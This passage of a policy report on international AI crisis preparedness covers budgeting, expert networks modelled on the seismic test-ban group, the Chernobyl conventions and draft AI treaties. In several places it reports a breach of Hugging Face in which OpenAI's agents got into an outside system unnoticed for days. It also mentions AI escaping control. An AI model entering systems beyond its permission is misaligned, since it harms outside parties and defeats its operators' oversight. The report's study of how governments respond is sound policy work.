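The calculation also omits the harm an agreement can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that premature or badly designed AI rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development and restrict defensive uses of AI. If a quarter of the agreements reached in crises did as much harm as the others did good, the net value of *b* would halve, from 0.3 to 0.15. The table shows how much that matters. However, a good draft may also raise *b* by preventing a bad agreement.

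The model also counts success twice when both routes work, although one agreement may be enough. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, correcting this moves the best share away from one half. With the long deadline and frequent windows, standing work should then get about 74% instead of 65%. The correction is smaller with the short deadline, when both routes are unlikely to succeed.

Finally, a planner can hold some money back until a crisis comes. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. When the funder could spend 10% of its money during a six-month alarm, the expected value of its work rose by 36%. The alarm also increased the best rate of spending before it, so a reserve did not replace early work. The funder also needed a plan for using the reserve, which for a ministry would mean arranging in advance who can release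 the money and which staff will leave their normal duties.

### Several actors with different strengths

Cook and Corlouer assume that one funder controls all the money. In AI diplomacy, ministries, foundations and international bodies each control a part, and the best share applies to their combined effort. Suppose they have 100 units in total and 20 should go to standing work. If the others already spend 30 of their 80 units on standing work, a ministry with the remaining 20 should put everything into crisis preparation. If it spent 20% of its own budget on standing work, it would add to work that already has too much support.

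Actors also differ in what they do well. Suppose a ministry has good contacts abroad and a foundation has good treaty lawyers. Each has 50 units of effort and is half as effective outside its speciality. If both divide their effort evenly, standing work and crisis preparation each receive 37.5 effective units. If both specialise, each kind of work receives 50. With square-root returns, specialising achieves about 15% more.

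Cotton-Barratt similarly suggested that early and late AI scenarios may call for a portfolio of separate efforts, because a single strategy may not handle both well. He also pointed out that an unusually good opportunity on one side is often worth more than a typical one on the other. A foundation that finds an excellent treaty lawyer should not reject the lawyer's project because crisis preparation has reached its planned share.

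Small actors have another reason to specialise. Some projects, such as inspection systems, may be worth little until they are complete. The square root does not fit these projects, because two half-funded ones can achieve less than one finished one. An even split is then a poor choice for a small foundation, although it may still suit the field as a whole.

Funders who specialise need to coordinate. If two funders both notice that nobody is drafting texts, they may both switch to drafting and leave standing work underfunded. One may also cut its own spending when the other starts. They can reduce these problems by sharing their plans before they set budgets. The specialists also have to meet, because the crisis bonus depends on drafters knowing what the diplomats have learned about their counterparts.

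### When a ranking is more useful

According to the Wikipedia article *Robust decision*, expected-value calculations often work best when uncertainty is well understood, and a planner with few options has little opportunity to build a robust strategy, meaning one that does well in many different futures. A small ministry choosing between two projects with known lead times can therefore reasonably use the formula.

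The calculation is less suitable when the people who must approve the budget disagree about the inputs. Plausible inputs produce answers from 3% to 97%, so each side can find a figure that supports its position. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to build scenarios, not as single estimates to optimise around. They compare this with planning for a conflict over Taiwan, which officials prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

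They would prioritize investments that are valuable whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise and forums for international coordination. Much of this is shared groundwork that the planner has already funded. The value of most remaining projects depends on the deadline or on a crisis, so the planner cannot divide the money between them using this advice alone.

A planner in that position can use minimax regret, which picks the split with the smallest worst-case loss. For the four original cases, a standing share of about 48% is never more than about 4% below the best possible value. Even if the right share turned out to be 3% or 97%, an even split would lose only about 18%, while a planner who chose 3% when the right share was 97% would lose about two-thirds. Gan found something similar for computing power. Among the rules tested, committing to a fixed division before knowing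 how safety research works lost little, unless the safety work also advanced AI capabilities.

Robust methods also have weaknesses. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses whether such rules are plausible only because people quietly assume probabilities, and whether settling for an acceptable result instead of seeking the best one is justified. The first concern applies to the 48% figure, which depends on the four chosen cases and the guesses for *a* and *b*. Adding more cases with short deadlines and frequent windows could change that figure without changing how likely such cases are.

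A ranking is most useful for choosing what to buy within each share. In the capability-based planning pilot, Mengesha and colleagues compared the capabilities needed for the worst crises with those needed for less severe global catastrophes. The worst crises added only the need to contain AI models, their computing power and the systems that run them. The ratings also suggest that existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber crises than to a loss of control over AI. These ratings are tentative, but they give a planner a reason to spend the crisis budget first on containment and other measures that officials could not arrange after a crisis had begun.

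## Keeping expert networks that can be used in an emergency

Working relationships between experts are also hard to arrange after a crisis has begun. An expert network brings together specialists from several countries who meet repeatedly and can reach their own governments. In an emergency it can give officials:

- a known person to call, whose judgement the caller has seen before;
- a shared technical vocabulary, so that "contained" means the same thing in both capitals;
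- worked-out options that specialists have already checked for obvious faults;
- a route to the decision-maker, usually through an adviser the minister already trusts.

Experts who meet regularly get to know each other and develop common terms with little extra effort, but a network that only holds meetings may lack options and access, which take deliberate work.

### Why governments turn to experts

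Political scientists call some expert networks epistemic communities. Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

Haas argues that experts gain influence when officials face processes they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. Officials then need someone to explain how the process works and what each choice would lead to, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough. The explanation can change what officials believe their country's interests are. Experts keep their influence longer if they take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas accepts that the balance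 of power between states still limits what experts can do. One contributor to the same journal issue studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

The experts do not all have to belong to one international group. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how American specialists developed the theory of nuclear arms control, how their government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and how the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The American community consisted of several factions that shared intellectual and political rivals, so experts can be useful without agreeing on everything. This matters for AI because specialists disagree widely about how close the dangers are. They may find it easier to agree on how to test a model or describe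 an incident.

Studies like these show how experts can influence policy, but not how often they do. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on the subject is limited to single case studies of groups of scientists. The main example below has the same weakness.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so states could not confidently ban all nuclear tests until seismologists could tell the two apart. Experts from East and West discussed the problem in Geneva in 1958 and met there occasionally until July 1973. Console (2025), who attended the 1973 meeting for Italy, recalls in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided afterward that occasional meetings would lead to nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent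 group with a consistent agenda and a clear mandate from governments.

Sweden formally proposed the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) in 1976, according to the records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976). The conference set up the group on 22 July, and it first met eleven days later. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban negotiations, reports that non-nuclear and non-aligned states pushed for the group partly to answer opponents who portrayed an underground ban as unverifiable.

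Experts from 27 states attended at least one of the first four sessions. On Console's list, the Soviet Union missed the first session but had joined by the summer of 1977, so the founders started without their most important rival. The GSE held 45 sessions in 20 years, typically lasting one or two weeks. The 32nd ran from 29 July to 9 August, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The group had only two chairmen, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary throughout. When the first chairman, Ulf Ericsson, died in November 1982, the group elected Dahlman within about three months. The members also knew each other socially, and the American expert Donald Springer invited everyone to a reception at his hotel once a session.

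The GSE's first report, in March 1978, already contained the basic design of the later monitoring system. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian seismological institute where they worked, more than fifty observatories would send data to international data centres over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system. The observatories would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its time and strength (Level I data). They would send full recordings (Level II data) only when someone asked for more information about a particular event.

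The group then tried out its ideas in three worldwide tests:

| Test | Dates | Participation | Data centres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Countries could exchange basic readings, but equipment and standards needed more work |
| Second | April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three, plus Canberra | Full recordings improved the analysis; one data centre would be better than several |
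| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | By the end, 133 stations and 60 countries | Arlington only | A complete system ran continuously, and its software went to the treaty organisation in Vienna |

For years the GSE could move only as fast as the Soviet government allowed. Soviet experts favoured small steps and did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador suggested exchanging full recordings as well as basic measurements. By March 1989 the group had a new design that used full recordings, and Soviet experts had begun travelling to workshops abroad.

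A third country's experts could also help settle a dispute between the two superpowers. The United States suspected that some Soviet tests had broken a 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974. But rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much more of an explosion's energy than rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same size. NORSAR's scientists compared two types of seismic wave and found that the one usually used overstated the size of explosions in the southern part of the Soviet site. In 1988 the superpowers set off calibration explosions at each other's sites, and NORSAR's estimate for the Soviet one was consistent with the limit. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the controversy disappeared after that, though they are describing their own institute's work.

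### How negotiators used the group

Negotiations on a complete test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. In March, GSE members presented their plans for the third test, and the negotiators realised that the new treaty organisation could reuse much of the test's data centre design, at a significant saving. The treaty's list of 50 main seismic stations came largely from those taking part in the test.

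Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the GSE since 1976, coordinated the work on the monitoring system. UNIDIR notes that many scientists in other delegations already knew and respected him. Under his direction, experts prepared six options for explosions of three sizes and worked out what each could detect. Marshall openly explained the policy consequences of each option. This made the disagreements less political, and delegations with few technical staff grew more confident in their decisions.

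The experts could also improvise. Late in 1995, China wanted another underwater-sound station north of Norway, and Russia refused. Marshall called a break, and two Norwegian delegates consulted colleagues at NORSAR. They proposed a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen instead. It could pick up some sound waves from the ocean after they reached land. The delegations accepted. The Norwegians had the four things a network supplies: colleagues they could ask, a technical language everyone in the room understood, an option they could develop quickly, and seats in the negotiation.

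It is less clear how much the 20 years of preparation contributed. The negotiators considered six technologies besides seismology, and experts had done much less international work on any of them. The treaty still included networks to detect radioactive material, underwater sound and infrasound (very low-frequency sound in the air), although none of these three technologies had its own long-standing expert group. The negotiators left out satellites, ground-based optical sensors and detectors of electromagnetic pulses. But many GSE members also worked on these six technologies in the negotiations, so comparing them with seismology probably understates the group's contribution.

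The experts could not settle questions about power and sovereignty. The United States insisted that states should be able to use their own intelligence when requesting an inspection, while China opposed this. They also disagreed about how many members of the treaty's 51-member council should have to approve an inspection. Diplomats eventually let states use their own information within the limits of international law and required 30 votes for an inspection. In January 1996, after most delegates thought they had finished designing the network, Russia demanded extra stations near the nuclear powers' test sites. The five nuclear powers negotiated a solution among themselves.

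The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it has not entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. UNIDIR reports that opponents there attacked the verification system, although the United States had obtained all its essential requirements. The CTBTO, the organisation building that system, still credits the GSE with keeping the idea of a ban alive when political will was missing, even if it progressed "in fits and starts".

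For AI planners, the case is strongest as evidence for preparing technical options. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because negotiators had more than two and a half years to use the experts' work. Lead times also varied, as the group produced a usable design within 20 months but took eight years to run its first worldwide test.

### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

The Pugwash conferences, which began in the Canadian village of that name in 1957, were less official. Scientists from both blocs attended as private individuals, and many had contacts in government. In 1962, Soviet and American participants suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each other's territory to reduce the need for inspections. Their governments then discussed the idea in test-ban talks.

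But the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and contained no verification system, so it did not include the black boxes. Historians disagree about how much Pugwash contributed to the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout also pushed governments towards an agreement. Official and unofficial influence are hard to separate because some Pugwash participants advised their governments. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended the 1960 conference in Moscow and became President Kennedy's science adviser the next year.

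Wiesner's career shows how an informal network can gain access to a decision-maker, and how much such a network depends on appointments it does not control. The GSE was safer in this respect because governments nominated its members and it reported to a disarmament conference.

### The AI networks

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend networks between AI experts in different countries, and point to those that already exist in cybersecurity. By 2026, the AI field had several networks that might be useful in a crisis. The last column of the table is a judgement of what each would lack.

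| Network | Members | Meetings or output | Access to government | Main gap in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao | Meetings in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between October 2023 and July 2025 | Informal, through well-connected members and joint statements | No official has to respond |
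| Authors of the International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts under Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies | A yearly report, with shorter updates | Direct, through the advisory panel | The work takes months |
| International network of AI security institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore | Meetings and joint tests since November 2024 | Direct, because the members are public bodies | China is not among the founding members |
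| US–China Track II dialogues | Academics, former officials and some company experts; one, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, began in 2019 | Varies between dialogues | Participants can brief officials privately | They may lack current facts or authority |

The networks with the best official access are not always those that connect the main rivals. The institutes can speak for their governments but do not give Washington a Chinese counterpart. The scientists' dialogues include Chinese members but have no authority to act. The International AI Safety Report draws on experts from both countries, but they review evidence for publication rather than answer urgent calls. Bengio's prominence in two of the networks helps while he is available, but both would need another contact if he were not.

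The July breach of Hugging Face does not show whether any of these networks works in an emergency, because METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, not which experts or officials in other countries were in contact. Private calls may have happened without a public record. A funder can ask each network's organisers whom they contacted in the week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, how long replies took and whether any official used the information. If they cannot give any examples, the network may still be good for scientific exchange, but the funder should not count it as crisis preparation.

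The investigation also showed that outside experts need a company's cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private firms control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Without access to that data, a network of professors and diplomats could have nothing to tell a minister in the first hours of a crisis, even if its members agreed on every definition. The network needs contacts inside the leading companies and some agreement on what they may disclose.

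### How networks fail

Governments sometimes cut channels during the tensions those channels exist to manage. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including those between regional commanders, and suspended climate talks. The US defence secretary's unanswered call followed in February 2023, and the two presidents did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until that November. Cancelling talks let Beijing show displeasure without giving up much, and a planner should expect governments to do the same with AI contacts.

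The GSE survived better, and kept meeting through the tense years after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned their own test-ban talks around 1980. Its place in a multilateral conference probably helped, because a state that walked out would have snubbed many others as well as its rival. Its narrow subject may also have helped. An AI network hosted by an international body or a neutral country could have the same protection, although the host could not make members respond in an emergency.

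Staff turnover is a slower problem. Suppose a quarter of the contacts on a list change jobs each year, independently of one another. After three years, the chance that a given contact is still in the job is 0.75³, or 42%. A call needs someone at both ends, and the chance that both contacts remain is only 18%. If each side also names a deputy, the chance that at least one person remains at each end is 44%. Updating the list helps more. One year after an update, the chance of having someone at both ends is 56% without deputies and 88% with them. Experience is harder to replace than a name on the list, because a new official may not know whether the person on the line tends to exaggerate.

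Money can also run short once an agreement exists. NORSAR's grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry fell for many years after Norway ratified the test-ban treaty in 1999. By late 2021 its managers had brought the grant back to about its 1999 level in real terms. The restored grant and some one-off money allowed NORSAR to recruit a new generation of specialists and keep someone on duty around the clock to advise the ministry. A funder who wants AI experts to answer at night has to pay for a rota, because nobody can do this unpaid indefinitely.

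A network can also become committed to one view. Haas's epistemic communities are effective partly because their members want similar policies, but that agreement may lead outsiders to see their evidence as advocacy. The GSE ran this risk, since some of its sponsors wanted to prove that a test ban was possible. Its worldwide trials of the detection system helped, because sceptics could examine what the system had detected.

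Official experts can be biased in the other direction. After the first fully contained underground test, in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked up the test's seismic signals no further than 400 kilometres away. When scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700, based on a recording in Alaska. According to Console, even the new figure was doubtful, because the same instrument had recorded many signals of similar strength that day.

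A whole group of experts can make the same mistake. In 1958, delegates in Geneva discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts and expected it to identify only a small percentage of events as weak as a one-kiloton explosion. Governments never built it, but Console reports that, judging from later networks, it would have worked worldwide down to magnitude 3 instead of magnitude 4. Ground movement is roughly ten times smaller at magnitude 3, so the experts had greatly underestimated their own methods. Doubts about monitoring were one reason the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and governments carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades, though they might have done so anyway for military reasons. Still, an AI network needs people whose job is to challenge the consensus, including pessimism about what inspectors could verify.

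### A specification for an AI network

The following specification combines the GSE's practice with changes for emergencies. The numbers are starting points for a planner to adjust.

| Feature | Suggested arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30–40 people at full meetings, with about eight on call for emergencies | A photograph of the GSE in March 1978 shows 34 people; a smaller group can talk within hours |
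| Meetings | Two a year, each lasting about a week, with small groups working in between | The GSE averaged just over two sessions a year |
| Mandate | Several years, from governments or an international body | Members can plan joint tests and keep meeting when relations worsen |
| Members | A technical expert and a serving official from each country, plus contacts at the leading AI companies | Experts need facts from companies and someone who can brief a minister |
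| Deputies | One for every emergency contact, with a check of the list every six months | People change jobs, travel and sleep |
| Practical work | A small joint test in the first year and a larger one by the third | Shared work reveals differences in terms and methods |
| Dissent | At least one member assigned to argue against each joint finding | This makes shared mistakes easier to notice |

The security rules can borrow the GSE's two levels of data. For an AI incident, Level I could be a short form saying when the incident began, what type of system it involved, which services it affected and whether operators had stopped it. Countries would share this form quickly and by default. Level II could include system logs or details of how the AI got through a company's defences, which a country would release only on request and to named people. Members should never exchange model weights or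 working attack methods. Ministries should clear the short form in advance so that experts can send it without waiting for a lawyer's permission. The official US–China incident channel could use the same form.

Members also need to know where their job ends. In the test-ban system, the international data centre locates and reports events, but governments decide whether someone has broken the treaty. An AI network could similarly establish what happened and leave blame to governments, which would make it easier for experts from rival states to sign a joint statement. But bare facts may be of little use to a country without its own specialists. For this reason, developing countries in the test-ban talks wanted the data centre to do more of the analysis. The network should therefore offer such countries help with interpretation.

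Meetings cost much less than testing. If 35 people attend two meetings a year, at an assumed $5,000 per person per meeting, travel and accommodation cost $350,000. Three permanent staff at $150,000 each would bring the total to $800,000, before translation, secure communications and the experts' own salaries. The data centre for the GSE's third test had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year at 1990s prices, nearly forty times as much. The United States paid to run it. Norway, which could not afford its own centre, contributed seismic stations, methods and staff. An AI network could also let a few rich members pay for computing and testing, as long as the others can see the results and send people to work on them.

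Filling gaps in existing networks is the quickest course for a planner who expects a short deadline and so has no time to build another GSE. This could mean paying for deputies and a duty rota, adding a serving official to a Track II dialogue, or arranging regular test calls between an AI security institute and a Chinese counterpart. With more time, secondments become worthwhile. During the GSE's third test, about ten people from different countries worked temporarily at the Arlington centre. One of them, NORSAR's chief analyst Bernt Hokland, spent eight months there and later worked for seven years as a lead analyst at the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

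## Writing agreements and mandates before they are needed

An expert can suggest a compromise during a break in the talks, as the Norwegians did with Jan Mayen, but governments need a written text to sign. An off-the-shelf text is a treaty, protocol or clause drafted before there is the political will to adopt it. Governments also need domestic mandates, because a minister who agrees to stop a dangerous model needs the legal power to do so immediately. Both the texts and the mandates can take months to prepare, and the opportunity to use them may last only a few months.

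### The conventions that followed Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had two sets of non-binding guidelines. One, from 1984, covered emergency help between states. The other, which the IAEA dates to 1985, covered which accidents to report and what information to exchange when radioactive material crosses a border. Within five months of the explosion, states had adopted treaties on both subjects.

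| Date in 1986 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April | The reactor explodes |
| 21 May | The IAEA's board decides to call government experts together |
| 21 July–15 August | The experts draft both conventions in Vienna |
| 25–29 August | Soviet specialists help to review the accident |
| 26 September | The IAEA's General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature |
| 27 October | The convention on notification enters into force |

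The experts came from 62 states and adopted both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Their work took 26 of the 153 days between the explosion and the adoption. Two months passed between the board's decision and their first session. Some of that time probably went into preparation, since the IAEA's published documents include working drafts of both agreements. Still, a government that wants a faster result should prepare the meeting as well as the text, by settling in advance who may call it, how many days' notice they must give, and who will chair it.

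The experts finished their text ten days before the accident review. They could do so because a duty to warn neighbours does not depend on why a reactor failed. Negotiators could likewise draft an agreement on AI incidents without knowing what caused them. Companies seldom explain fully why an AI incident happened, so negotiators who waited for explanations might wait a long time.

The drafters based the notification convention on the earlier guidelines for reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to write, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that an accident may affect. The state must then supply eight kinds of information, including the assumed cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken or planned. Each party also names a contact point that is available at all times.

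The guidelines did not settle which accidents a treaty should cover. Delegations proposed several versions of the scope, and some experts recorded reservations. The article they adopted lists reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and radioactive sources, even those that power spacecraft, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. States may choose to report other accidents, and China declared that it would. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a state can opt out of both. Making the hardest points optional probably helped the experts reach consensus in under four weeks.

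The new convention's trigger was a more serious weakness. The duty to notify applies only if a release could matter for radiological safety in another country, so a government that underestimated an accident could still stay silent. The Soviet Union had helped to write the earlier guidelines but was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation, said officials had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would cross the border. The Los Angeles Times noted that Soviet authorities did not make clear whether the convention would have made any difference.

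An AI agreement should therefore tie warnings to events that operators can observe without first estimating the harm. Even that rule would not have brought an immediate warning of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI took days to notice what its agents had done. Governments also need to require companies to look for such breaches.

Chernobyl is good evidence that states can adopt a modest text quickly when they have worked on the subject before. It is much weaker evidence that they could quickly adopt a treaty to limit AI training, since neither convention required anyone to close a reactor. No one can tell how long the drafting would have taken without the guidelines.

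### How to write an off-the-shelf text

Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for an off-the-shelf text. States should agree in advance on its scope, main duties and wording, and broadly on how to handle breaches. The text should be modular and easy to adjust after adoption. The people who will implement it should be ready to use established enforcement mechanisms, with or without new ones.

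Rival states that agree on the main duties in advance have already done part of the negotiating. Political scientists call this early stage prenegotiation, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite William Zartman's 1989 essay on its phases and functions. They argue that quiet periods suit this work because states can agree on wording without committing money or accepting a legal obligation. Questions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty can wait until states approve the text.

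The questions that drafters postpone are often the ones that prevent agreement, which leaves the hardest bargaining for the crisis. Drafters can reduce this problem by writing two or three options for each postponed question and noting who is likely to object, much as Peter Marshall's experts did with their six options for monitoring nuclear tests.

The steps below use a short agreement on AI incident notices as an example.

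1. Choose the trigger. It could be an AI agent getting into an outside system without permission. Drafters should try it on past incidents. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach but not the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which would need a different text.
2. Fix the scope and core duties. One page should say which companies and systems the text covers and what governments must do, such as send a notice within 24 hours and answer questions about it.
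3. Draft separable modules. Notices, joint investigations, help for the affected country and a temporary pause of the model could be four modules, each of which still works if leaders delete the others.
4. Leave blanks for numbers that will go out of date. Each blank needs a default value and a rule about who can change it, or leaders will spend the night arguing about a number.
5. Name the body that will carry out the text. An existing one is quicker. Some bodies can even prepare their own protocols without a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could do so for financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's technology office for incidents that cross borders.
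6. Secure a sponsor. A think tank can write a text, but it takes a government to propose it at a summit. A second sponsor from another bloc makes the text look less like a trap.
7. Set a revision date. A named person should review the text every year, with a budget for the work and permission to scrap it.

The trigger deserves the most testing. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure for looser standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. He also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, or what would happen if they crossed it, cooperation collapsed even among those who wanted it. States therefore have a reason to agree on a definite threshold, even when experts think the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

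### Stale drafts, the wrong crisis and rules written by a few

Numbers in a draft agreement can go out of date quickly. Many proposed AI treaties apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations when the draft is written would need only 10²⁵/3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²³, four years later. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would then be about 80 times too high to cover that model. After eight years, the average wait for a window under the earlier starting estimate, it would be more than 6,000 times too high.

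Several proposals therefore include regular reviews. One draft treaty, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. A draft held in reserve has no parties to hold such meetings, so its sponsor has to pay someone to review it. Mengesha expects monitoring systems without continuous funding to decay into occasional check-ins, and reviews of unused drafts could easily become just as infrequent.

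Political assumptions can also become outdated. If security officials negotiate a text and the first major shock is to jobs, Leicht expects governments to have to start again. He would prefer many short proposals for different triggers, each written in the language of the officials who would use it, to one detailed proposal. A text for labour ministries, for example, would look like other labour agreements. Some duties, such as naming contacts and preserving records, are useful in almost any AI crisis. Drafters can put these in a common core and write separate modules for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. An unforeseen crisis would then make only some of the work useless.

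Another risk is that the states with the most lawyers will write the rules for everyone. Lower-income countries found after 2008 that a crisis leaves little time to object, and a finished draft can make this worse. The Chernobyl negotiations suggest that wider participation need not take long. The chairman was Dutch, his deputies came from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany, and the 62 states finished within a month, though the subject was narrow and familiar, which made this easier. A sponsor can get some of the benefit of wider participation by showing the draft early to a few countries that would have to follow it, including some without AI companies, and recording their objections beside the clauses.

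### A draft that waited for years

The Kigali Amendment, which phases down refrigerant gases called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), shows that a draft agreement can still be useful years after it is written. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, an American-led draft was ready years before states agreed politically, and this sped up a global agreement. The main reason to reduce HFCs is that they warm the climate. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the result as protecting the ozone layer, but HFCs do little damage to ozone, and industry adopted them to replace gases that do.

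States used an ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to deal with a different problem because it already had members, meetings and rules for amendments. They only had to draft changes to part of a working agreement. The closest equivalent for AI would be a new module for an existing agreement on cybersecurity or biological weapons, which may be easier to keep ready than a treaty with its own organisation.

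Kigali is weaker evidence for writing a complete text in advance. The amendment sets different timetables for different groups of countries, and one sponsor cannot settle these alone. Wilkinson and colleagues do not compare the early draft with the final version, so their account does not show how much negotiating the draft saved. Kigali is a good reason to keep a draft alive through years of disagreement, but it did not follow a sudden disaster, so it does not show how a draft would fare in a crisis.

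### How the existing AI drafts measure up

Leicht asks whether a proposal is narrow and modular enough for leaders to use in a crisis meeting at two in the morning. He thinks many existing proposals fail this test because they assume a long period of institution-building. The ratings below are this report's judgements, not Leicht's, of how well some of the best-known texts meet it.

| Text | Is it narrow? | Can leaders adopt a part? | Use in a late-night meeting |
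|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty, 2025 | No. It covers audits, security, cloud companies and inspections | Yes, particularly the duties for cloud companies | A few clauses |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | No. It limits both training and research | Yes, particularly the early steps | Secure lines and first disclosures |
| Miotti and Wasil's prohibition treaty, 2023 | Yes, in its main rule, a cap on computing power | Hardly, because the cap needs a new monitoring organisation | Little |
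| Red lines from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Yes. Each concerns one kind of danger | Yes, line by line | Good, once governments add tests and consequences |

Scholefield and colleagues wrote the conditional treaty after reviewing earlier proposals. It would let developers train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. AI security institutes would examine the models during development, and governments would have to pause a project if an institute found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

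The treaty depends on tests that are not yet good enough. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so after a crisis leaders might have no agreed way to decide when a paused project could restart. A few of the treaty's clauses would be easier to use, such as one requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power those customers use. Scholefield and colleagues think governments can introduce such rules at home without waiting for a treaty. A drafter could put this clause on one page and keep it ready.

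Miotti and Wasil's treaty is simple to explain, but its cap of 10²¹ operations is one ten-thousandth of the level at which the EU's AI Act starts treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Leaders would need to know how many ordinary products the cap affected before they could sign. The draft by Scher and colleagues is harder to explain, but leaders could adopt just its early confidence-building steps.

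Leicht's test measures how easily leaders could adopt a text, not whether it would be enough. He accepts that critics will find dangers that narrow proposals do not cover. For example, an agreement to send notices will not contain an AI system that has escaped control. For such cases, a comprehensive treaty is worth keeping in reserve, with a short summary of which parts leaders need first and which depend on each other.

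Red lines, which name things that AI developers or systems must never do, are shorter still. At the UN in September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines. Wilkinson and colleagues would link each line to a response, so that crossing it would activate a protocol such as threat reporting. Without that link, leaders can endorse a red line in a crisis and then disagree about what it requires.

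The Shanghai framework comes closer to a usable text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the framework's yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable risks. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework names tests to measure how close a model is to crossing it. Crossing a line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. Several Western companies have policies with a similar structure, so drafters of a joint text could build on existing policies.

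These rules are voluntary, however, so companies can neglect or change them. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A red line for governments should therefore name an outside tester and a consequence that the company cannot waive.

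### Who may act at home

A promise to pause a model means little if no official can order a company to pause it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend contingency powers that would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open international channels. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers to prevent misuse.

They also want the powers to start automatically when a defined event occurs. This saves time if officials hesitate, but it is risky when the cause is unclear. For example, officials blamed old equipment for the stoppage of US flights on 13 November, but a trigger based on the nationwide failure of a transport system that uses AI could have activated emergency AI powers. It seems safer to let a trigger start only minor steps, such as saving records and calling contacts. A named official should decide on anything that shuts down a service.

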